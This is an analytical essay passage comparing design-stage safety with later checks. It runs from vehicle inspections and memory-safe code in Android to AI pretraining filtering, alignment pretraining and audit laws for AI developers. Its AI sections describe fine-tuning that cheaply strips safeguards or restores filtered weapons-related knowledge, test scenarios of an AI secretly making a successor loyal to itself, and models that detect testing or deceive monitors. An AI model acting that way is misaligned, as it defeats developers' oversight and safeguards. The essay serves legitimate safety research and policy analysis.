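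By contrast, a study by Prithvi Acharya and colleagues found 5.5% fewer road deaths in states with inspection programmes, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *Study finds fewer roadway fatalities in states with inspection programs*. CITA, an association that promotes vehicle inspection, paid for part of the research, as CITA's *The benefits of safety inspection in the US* acknowledges. The estimate looks high. If component failure is a factor in at most 7% of crashes, inspections would have to prevent most of those crashes to reduce deaths by 5.5%, unless defects contribute to a larger share of fatal crashes. The New Jersey result and the Norwegian trial seem more credible, and the true effect on accidents is probably small.

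### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control brakes a car automatically when it starts to skid, which helps the driver keep control. All new cars and light trucks in the United States have had to include it since September 2011, according to *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2008–2012* (2014), a summary by NHTSA, the federal road safety agency.

In an early evaluation using crash records from 1997 to 2004, NHTSA estimated that stability control reduced fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% for cars and 70% for light trucks and vans. The reduction in all police-reported crashes was much smaller, at 8% for cars and 10% for light trucks and vans. These smaller figures are the fairest to compare with the Norwegian trial, in which any effect of inspections was probably below 3%.

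Estimates of stability control's effectiveness come from non-randomized comparisons and have changed considerably. In 2014, NHTSA lowered one measure of effectiveness for cars from 55% to 37.8% and raised it for light trucks and vans from 50% to 55.9%. The earlier figures applied only to fatal single-vehicle crashes that did not begin with a pedestrian, cyclist or animal, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts*. NHTSA called one of its earlier estimates "implausibly high" and attributed it to a shortage of data. Analysts also had to separate the effect of stability control from that of rollover curtains (airbags that protect people's heads when a vehicle rolls), which many light trucks gained at about the same time.

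Even with these uncertainties, stability control seems to prevent a larger share of crashes than periodic inspection does, partly because it addresses a more common hazard. Drivers often lose control of cars that have no defects, for example by skidding on ice, and inspection can't prevent those crashes. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that built-in safety works better than later checks when both address the same hazard.

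Design standards need checks too. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the stability control standard, and NHTSA tests some of them. But these tests are more efficient than annual inspections, which find faults such as worn tyres one car at a time. Cars of the same model share a design, so NHTSA can learn a lot about 100,000 cars by testing one.

Inspections can reach every car on the road within a year or two, while stability control spreads only as people replace their cars. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011-2015* estimates that stability control saved 896 lives in 2011 and 1,949 in 2015.

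### Memory errors in Android

Software provides a better comparison because Google used both approaches against the same hazard. A program keeps its data in numbered slots of memory. In older languages such as C and C++, the programmer has to make sure that the program uses only its own slots. Suppose a program sets aside ten slots for a name and somebody enters fifteen characters. If the programmer forgot to check the length, the last five characters overwrite whatever was stored in the next five slots. This error is called a buffer overflow, and an attacker who chooses those characters carefully may be able to take over the device. In another common error, "use after free", a program gives up some memory and later uses it again, although it may by then contain something else.

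A memory-safe language takes this responsibility away from the programmer. Java and Kotlin check every access while the program runs and release memory only when nothing refers to it. Rust also checks lengths, but it prevents most use-after-free errors before the program runs, because its compiler (which turns code into a working program) rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. These languages prevent almost all memory errors, though a programmer can still make other mistakes.

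For more than a decade, memory errors made up over 65% of vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) across the software industry, according to Google (2022). Companies had tried patching flaws after discovery, adding defences that make them harder to exploit, and "fuzzing", or feeding a program many malformed inputs to see whether it crashes. Around 2019, Google's Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old code in place.

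The table combines the 2022 figures with those from Google (2024). The last column follows from the other two.

| Year | Memory-error vulnerabilities | Share of all Android vulnerabilities | Implied number of other vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | about 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | about 150 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% | about 115 |

In 2025 the share fell below 20%, according to Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, who used data for most of the year.

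The share of memory errors slightly overstates the improvement, because it also falls when other vulnerabilities become more common. Other vulnerabilities roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, perhaps because people who hunt for flaws turned to them or because Android grew, and the total stayed at around 20 a month. But the number of memory errors fell by 84% between 2019 and 2024, and these tend to be the most dangerous flaws. In 2022, they were 36% of Android's vulnerabilities but 86% of those that Google rated critical.

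### Why checks still mattered

It may seem odd that vulnerabilities fell so quickly when most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. The explanation is that people gradually find and fix the errors in old code. If an error survives for λ years on average, the share of errors remaining after *t* years is:

share remaining = e^(−*t*/λ)

Google's estimate of λ is about 2.5 years, which implies that five-year-old code contains 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. (With the longer lifetimes found in wider research on open-source software, the figure is 3.4.)

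Suppose a code base contains 1,000 hidden memory errors, and each year programmers add 400 while testers and users find 400. If a safer language cuts new errors to 100 a year, and testers and users keep finding the same share of errors, about 350 will remain after five years. If the company instead keeps the old language and finds errors twice as fast, the number will settle at 500, and the company will have to keep up the extra effort indefinitely. If nobody looked for errors, the original 1,000 would remain even with the safer language. The decline in Google's memory errors therefore depended both on the change of language, which reduced the number of new errors, and on years of checking, which removed old ones.

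Google had no comparison group, and during the same years it also added a hardened memory allocator (the component that assigns memory), several error-detection tools, and more fuzzing. Google argues that these other defences can't explain the change, because other projects adopted the same tools without a similar change. This argument is reasonable, but Google promotes Rust and is reporting on its own work.

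Vander Stoep's comparison of the languages themselves is more striking. Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust had one known memory-safety vulnerability, which developers fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in Android's older C and C++ code. One case is very little data, but a true rate five times higher would still be about a thousand times lower than the rate in C and C++. People have also had less time to find flaws in the newer Rust code, but this could hardly explain such a large gap.

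The one Rust error also shows why Google keeps its other defences. It occurred in "unsafe" Rust, the roughly 4% of the code where programmers switch off some of the language's protections, usually to work with hardware or older software. The hardened allocator would have stopped an attacker from exploiting it.

Writing safer code has not slowed Google's programmers down. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and developers had to reverse medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Programmers may choose Rust for easier jobs, but many of them write both languages, and Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size.

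### Removing dangerous knowledge from AI models

Developers usually add safety measures to an AI model in post-training, for example by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. If they publish the model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on a small set of examples, and a few hundred steps are often enough to undo these safeguards. Researchers have therefore tested whether a model is safer if it never learns the dangerous material.

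In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their stricter filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen", or about 8% of the documents. In the milder version, a small classifier model reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

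The researchers compared filtering with "circuit breaking", a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. They used a public test of biology facts that are relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also created a second test in which the model could not compare the answers.

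Before any attack, the two methods worked about equally well. Circuit breaking worked slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering worked slightly better on the second test, where filtered models did no better than chance. Neither method harmed general knowledge much. But fine-tuning, even on ordinary Wikipedia text, quickly disabled circuit breaking, while the same text restored none of the knowledge missing from filtered models. Filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the post-training methods withstood.

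Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information it was given. Filtered models did well on the test when they were given a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped here, and models with both protections held up best across the range of attacks. But no model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text. An AI agent that can search the web may find such text itself, although a person could often find it too.

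### How durable the filtering is

Other experiments suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. These models were too small to do anything dangerous, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens, because a harmless article may contain one dangerous passage. After token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. After document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

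Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by making the model worse at medicine on purpose. During pretraining, they regularly interrupted the normal process for a step that pushed the model away from predicting medical text correctly. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to bring each model up to the level of an unfiltered one. For models with about 1 billion weights, the results were:

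| Method | Tokens needed to restore performance |
|---|---|
| Document filtering alone | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then a post-training method for removing knowledge | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression during pretraining was about 14 times as durable as the post-training method, but 2 million tokens is only about 1.5 million words, or perhaps fifteen books. The table also shows that an attacker could undo document filtering with a few hundred pages, which seems to contradict the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. However, Glarou and Jaggi tested how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues used larger models and tested whether they could answer specific questions. A figure for how much fine-tuning filtering withstands therefore means little without a description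 of the test.

The attack also costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of the long fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. They tested models trained on proteins instead of text, with 8 million to 3 billion weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and had almost no effect on their predictions of other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model.

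O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker to have more trouble finding good data than paying for computing. Their fine-tuning data came from a project that cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material may be harder to collect. Filtering is a much weaker defence when the material is public, so it seems most useful for specialised knowledge that is hard to find, and against attackers who lack the expertise to assemble it.

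AI companies have used filtering on their own models, but they publish few details. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the random-guessing baseline, without harming useful abilities. OpenAI said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model, according to Fortune (2025). *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the developer combined pretraining filters with safety post-training but left filters designed for individual harms to future work.

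### Shaping behaviour

Filtering is less successful when the aim is to change how a model behaves. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures of web text. After the same kind of safety post-training, all of the models refused nearly all harmful requests. The researchers then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, as an ordinary customer might, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

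| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus careful rewrites of unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus explanations of why things are harmful | 20.0% |
| The same plus warning tags on unsafe text | about 8% |

A test just after post-training would have missed these differences, because every model then looked safe. The mathematics training then brought back the old behaviour in models whose safety came only from post-training. When the researchers added the warning tags only during later fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded, nearly four times as many as when the tags were present in pretraining.

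Training on only the safest text made the model slightly worse, perhaps because it had not been trained on harmful requests and so hadn't learned how to respond to them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering works better on weapons knowledge. A precise scientific fact may appear in only a few documents, so a developer can remove it. A tendency such as rudeness or obedience to harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts, and a model can learn it from almost any text. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results.

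*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It describes an artificial world in which every training document was safe, yet models combined what they had learned into unsafe behaviour. A filter that examines documents one at a time can't prevent this. The Nimrod's fire risk arose in a similar way, from a combination of changes that each looked safe.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

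A model may also learn how to behave from what people write about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), using models with 6.9 billion weights. They wrote 4,174 questions that give an AI assistant two options, one of which serves the AI at its developers' expense. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals.

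A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad option 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in difficult situations reduced it to 9%, with these documents making up about 1% of the training data. The researchers had generated the documents from the test questions, so the model might have learned the answers. But the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on a separate set of questions with no matching documents.

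The benefit remained after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with the extra documents chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained with the extra documents scored a few percentage points lower on average on general ability tests.

However, the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse by people, while the test concerned AI systems that deceive their developers or seek power. Post-training on examples of deception and power-seeking might have closed much of the gap. Each model also came from a single training run, because a run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. Finally, the test had models choose between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world.

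The results also raise doubts about how early safety measures have to start. When Tice and colleagues added good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training, the final model chose the bad option 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% when they added them throughout. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that models were often safest when safety measures began after 20% or 60% of pretraining, rather than at the start. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) intervened even later. Between pretraining and the usual safety training, they trained models on documents discussing how the developer wants them to behave, and they report that this substantially reduced harmful behaviour in AI agents.

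The content of training seems to matter at least as much for behaviour as its timing, so developers could improve a safety measure without repeating all of pretraining. In this respect AI differs from a chemical plant, where the best safety options are no longer available after construction.

Researchers can't yet predict these effects well. Tice and colleagues also trained a model on extra stories about badly behaved AI. This model did slightly worse than the ordinary model before post-training but better afterwards, possibly because it had learned to recognise the behaviour that post-training discouraged.

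### Proofs of safety

Some researchers want to go beyond training and prove that an AI system is safe. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

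In an automatic insulin pump, for example, the world model would describe how insulin changes a patient's blood sugar, and the specification would give a safe range. The verifier would have to prove that the pump keeps blood sugar within that range for every patient the model covers. This could provide much stronger evidence than a clean test record, because a proof also covers untested cases. But the proof would not apply to a patient whose body works differently from the model.

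Researchers have produced guarantees for narrow systems. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of small neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Similarly, Rust's compiler checks that ordinary programs follow rules that prevent memory errors. Nobody appears to have produced a comparable guarantee for a general-purpose AI model. AI systems have become much better at writing computer-checked proofs, so finding a proof may be easier than deciding what to prove. Defining a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm would require a description of most of society, whereas the rule against using memory that a program has given up is short and exact.

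### Where design works best

Built-in safety has worked best against hazards that engineers could define in advance and remove without losing much of value. Memory errors fit this description almost perfectly, because programmers know exactly what they are, hardly any software needs them, and a compiler can reject most of them. Skids are harder to eliminate, but engineers can describe them precisely enough for a car's computer to respond to them. Inspections and testing remain useful for worn parts and old code, which better designs for new products do not fix.

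Detailed knowledge of how to make a weapon also partly fits the description, because developers can list many of the relevant topics and filtering makes the knowledge harder to restore. But the same biology may help someone design a vaccine. Anthropic has described a method that, instead of deleting such knowledge, confines it to parts of a model that the developer can switch on or off. This could let trusted researchers use the knowledge while others cannot.

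Larger models may also need stricter filters, because they learn more from each example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats this as an open question, as it does when models can work out dangerous capabilities from harmless data. The published experiments can't settle either question, because most used models with fewer than 7 billion weights, far less capable than the leading systems, and tested them on harmless substitutes for the real danger. Larger experiments are possible, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that work on pretraining data is expensive, prone to error and slow to produce results.

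The conditions are least likely to hold for deception, power-seeking and harms that nobody has yet identified. A developer can't remove every text that might teach a model to deceive, because these include novels, history books and accounts of fraud. A model that knew nothing about deception might also be worse at recognising it. Adding examples of good behaviour looks more promising than filtering, but it only makes bad behaviour less likely, so somebody still has to test the finished model.

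Filtering also needs to be checked. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the frontier developers that had mentioned filtering gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result. An outsider who can only query the finished model may find that it doesn't provide certain information, but can't easily tell whether the developer filtered that information out of the training data or trained the model to withhold it. To find out, an auditor would need to examine the training data and the filter, or fine-tune the model and see how quickly the knowledge returns.

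## Audit duties for AI systems and their developers

An auditor can examine a developer's training data only if the law requires the developer to cooperate or the developer agrees to. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the companies that train the most capable AI models, but those audits don't start until 2028. Under older audit duties for hiring software, Facebook and large online platforms, many employers published nothing, and some auditors missed or could not judge what mattered most. No study appears to have tested whether any of these duties reduced harm.

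### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that helps employers screen job candidates. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

The required audit is narrow. The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 28% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.70. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes 0.70 can keep using the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that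 the rules also let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Few employers published audits at first. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because some used no such software and others may have fallen outside the city's definition. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because an outsider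 can't tell an exempt employer from one ignoring the law. By November 2024, researchers could find 116 audits.

An employer with a poor ratio has a reason not to publish it, since doing so could help a rejected candidate sue. Fines for not publishing can reach $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year of illegal use could cost about $547,000. These fines may be large enough to deter employers, but only if the city finds those who break the law.

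The New York State comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one possible violation. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies. If all 17 were real, the department had caught about 6% of the violations at the companies it checked.

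The department otherwise relied on complaints and received only two in those two years. Candidates are unlikely to complain about software they don't know about, and an employer that ignores the law won't have told them. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

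In 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission settled charges that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement order required an outside assessment of the company's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC did the early assessments, and concluded that Facebook's privacy controls worked well enough to provide reasonable assurance from February 2015 to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that an academic had passed data about its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people.

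The law professor Chris Hoofnagle warned in 2016 that such assessments were weaker than audits. A company could list its own controls, and the assessor would judge whether they worked as described. If the company had no effective control over what outside apps did with users' data, an assessor who started from that list might never examine the problem.

In 2019, the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook and rewrote the terms of its earlier order. The new order gives the FTC a say in who assesses the company's privacy programme. It also requires the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests rather than rely primarily on managers' assertions. In 2023, the FTC said that the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the programme that posed substantial risks to the public. Facebook's owner, Meta, disputed the FTC's case.

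The new terms may have produced the tougher report, as the reforms in Gujarat did, but the scandal would have made any assessor more careful. Still, the contrast shows that two assessments of the same company can mean very different things, depending on what the order requires the assessor to do.

### Platform audits in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. Platforms choose and pay their auditors, but an auditor can't serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or sell it related services in the year before or after the audit. Within a month of receiving the auditor's recommendations, the platform must report how it will act on them and justify any it won't follow. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide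 turnover.

The first reports came out in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited Meta's and Google's platforms, the consultancy FTI audited X, and a much smaller company, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia. The auditors judged compliance with each legal duty positive, positive with comments or negative. Under the Commission's rules, a single failed duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so a platform that misses a detail in its advertising archive can get the same overall opinion as one that fails in most respects.

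In several reports, auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This is understandable, because a conclusion could contradict the Commission or prejudice a case. But it made the audits least informative about the conduct that worried the Commission most.

Auditors also had trouble with vague duties. The Act requires platforms to assess "systemic" risks, such as harm to children or elections, and to take reasonable measures against them. An auditor can check whether a platform finished its risk assessment on time and consulted the right people. But the law does not specify how much risk may remain, and auditors often worked from definitions and benchmarks that the platform had supplied. Coglianese and Lazer's work predicts this weakness in management-based rules.

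These audits contributed little to the first fine under the Act. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It had sent X preliminary findings on all three in July 2024, months before the first audit reports appeared. Audits may still have led platforms to fix smaller faults that never reached the Commission.

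### Rules for frontier developers

The newer rules differ widely in what they require of auditors. The table leaves out three laws in California and Virginia that do not themselves require an audit.

| Rule | What the auditor checks | Who does it | Access | Publication | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Compliance with the law, including the developer's own safety framework | Private auditor, chosen and paid by the developer | All materials "reasonably necessary" | Summary and redacted report | $1m, then $3m per violation |
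| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Compliance with the Act and the most serious risks from a model | The Commission or experts it appoints | The model, including its source code | Not required | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15m if higher |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | The model's dangerous abilities and safeguards | Outside evaluators, usually chosen by the developer | Enough to evaluate the model | Summaries, where needed | None of its own |
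| White House accord, voluntary | Not set out in the published deadlines | External auditor hired by the company | Not set out | Not set out | None |

### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must also publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a poorly supervised model, or a model that escapes its developer's control.

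The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had similar transparency laws, but only Illinois requires a third-party audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Amendments clarified who could be an auditor and what the audit should include, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic, and delayed the law's effective date from 2027 to 2028, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports. (Some duties, such as filing a disclosure statement, still begin in 2027.)

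The auditor must have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The law doesn't limit how long an auditor may serve the same developer, and the developer can replace an auditor it finds too strict. The auditor therefore still has the motive for leniency that DeAngelo described.

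The developer must let the auditor see unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law, and any other materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The law doesn't specify whether the auditor may test models or inspect their weights, so auditors and developers may disagree about what is reasonably necessary.

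The audit report must explain any material departure from the law, assess the developer's internal controls in detail and describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and information that could harm security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The state receives only the redacted copy, so the regulator will find it hard to tell whether the auditor did a good job. The law also does not provide for routine re-checks like those in Gujarat.

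The framework is probably the weakest point. It must cover ten subjects, including how the developer protects model weights and handles risks from models it uses internally. But the developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and chooses its own safeguards. Since breaking the framework is itself a violation, a cautious lawyer might advise the developer to promise less. An auditor could then truthfully report full compliance with a framework that tolerates too much risk.

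The fines are small for companies of this size. A first violation costs at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the minimum revenue at which the duty applies. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that a months-long audit with good access to a developer would cost $1 million or more, so paying the first fine might cost no more than a thorough audit. Repeat violations, bad publicity and lawsuits elsewhere make a developer unlikely to choose the fine. It would more plausibly buy the cheapest audit that satisfies the law.

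Besides audits, SB 315 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It also bars them from retaliating against safety staff who report violations or serious dangers. These duties would give Illinois evidence that doesn't come through the auditor, much as incident reports do in aviation.

### Licensing the auditors

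California and Virginia have started with the auditors. California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for "independent verification organizations", its term for outside AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling or carrying out AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study licensing such auditors and recommend a law. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that Virginia's legislators will consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised legislators on several of them.

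A register lets a state exclude an auditor that does bad work, but only once someone has discovered the bad work. In the shrimp pilot, certification bodies rated themselves far more highly than the FDA did after visiting them. California will probably need similar visits, or independent repeats of some audits, if registration is to be more than a formality. California also needs a standard to audit against. The coalition describes the AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST as the only generally recognised one, and that framework is voluntary and under revision.

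### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives public authorities a larger role in checking AI systems. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code, but the Act does not require an annual third-party audit. Experts appointed by the Commission do not need to please the developer, so this arrangement is closer than the Illinois law to the reformed audits in Gujarat.

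A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a suitable evaluator after a proper search. Signing makes it easier to show compliance with the Act, but companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, may comply in other ways.

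For "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, the EU's AI Act mostly lets the company that makes the system assess its own compliance. It requires a private certifier mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already needed one. The EU therefore doesn't require an independent bias audit like New York's for most hiring tools, although its rules on their design, data and documentation are much broader.

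### The White House accord

In September 2026, the Trump administration announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six companies signed the accord: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

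The accord had no deadlines until the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed that by 31 December it would hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

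The commitments are voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) likewise describes the accord as nonbinding. No deadline requires the auditors to finish an audit, and a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a weak auditor for a narrow review. The accord may still matter, because it covers Nvidia, which is better known for chips than for models, and because a company that has hired an auditor will find it awkward to publish nothing. But the auditors will start work before the companies' minimum standards are due, so they may have little to audit against at first.

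### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators now have far more access than any American law requires. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large American banks. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

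OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its embedded evaluators. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter more than a redaction if it lasts past the model's release, because a warning would then come too late to affect the release decision.

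Neither arrangement appears to have produced a published report by early December. The closest earlier example is METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first real audits of a frontier developer. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but criticised parts of the reasoning. The criticism is a better sign than a simple endorsement would have been, though METR relied on Anthropic for much of the evidence.

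Embedded evaluators can see how a company behaves on an ordinary day, while a visiting auditor may see behaviour that has improved for the visit, as in the hospitals during survey weeks. Embedded evaluators can attend meetings, learn which warnings managers ignored and notice a model that nobody mentioned to outsiders. The National Academies committee on offshore safety similarly complained that strict independence rules kept inspectors from spending time with crews. Access to internal records also helps when a model behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested.

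The main objection is that evaluators who work alongside a company's staff every day may come to think like them. James Kwak, a law professor, calls this "cultural capture". He argues that regulators are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, look up to or know socially, even if no money changes hands. Evaluators at AI companies may be especially exposed to this because they often come from the same small research community as the developers' staff and may well work for a developer next.

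Banking gives some reason to worry that examiners who work on site will be captured by the company they oversee. In 2012, about 65 federal examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase while its traders in London lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the trades had breached the bank's risk limits more than 300 times in the first four months of that year, and that the examiners had failed to follow up on warning signs. But the bank had withheld information from them, so capture was at most part of the explanation. The regulator later moved some of its examiners out of the banks after an outside review questioned the arrangement.

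Supporters can reply that rotation reduces the risk of capture. The US nuclear regulator has kept inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s and limits how many years each can stay at one site. AI evaluators could also rotate, and accept a waiting period before taking a job at a company they had assessed. A second team with no ties to the company could review the first team's evidence. But the company could still end the arrangement. American nuclear plants and banks can't dismiss their examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited theirs. An evaluator that depends on an invitation may soften a report to keep its access, even if it takes no money from the developer.

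### Levels of assurance

An "audit" could be a three-week test through a public interface or years of work inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how strong a conclusion an audit can support. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical work | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to months testing one system, with some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
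| 2, moderate | Months of work with internal records, staff interviews and repeats of the company's own tests | Problems in areas nobody sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years with full access to models and continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous verification, including checks of hardware and surprise inspections | Evasion methods unknown to the designers | Several million dollars a year |

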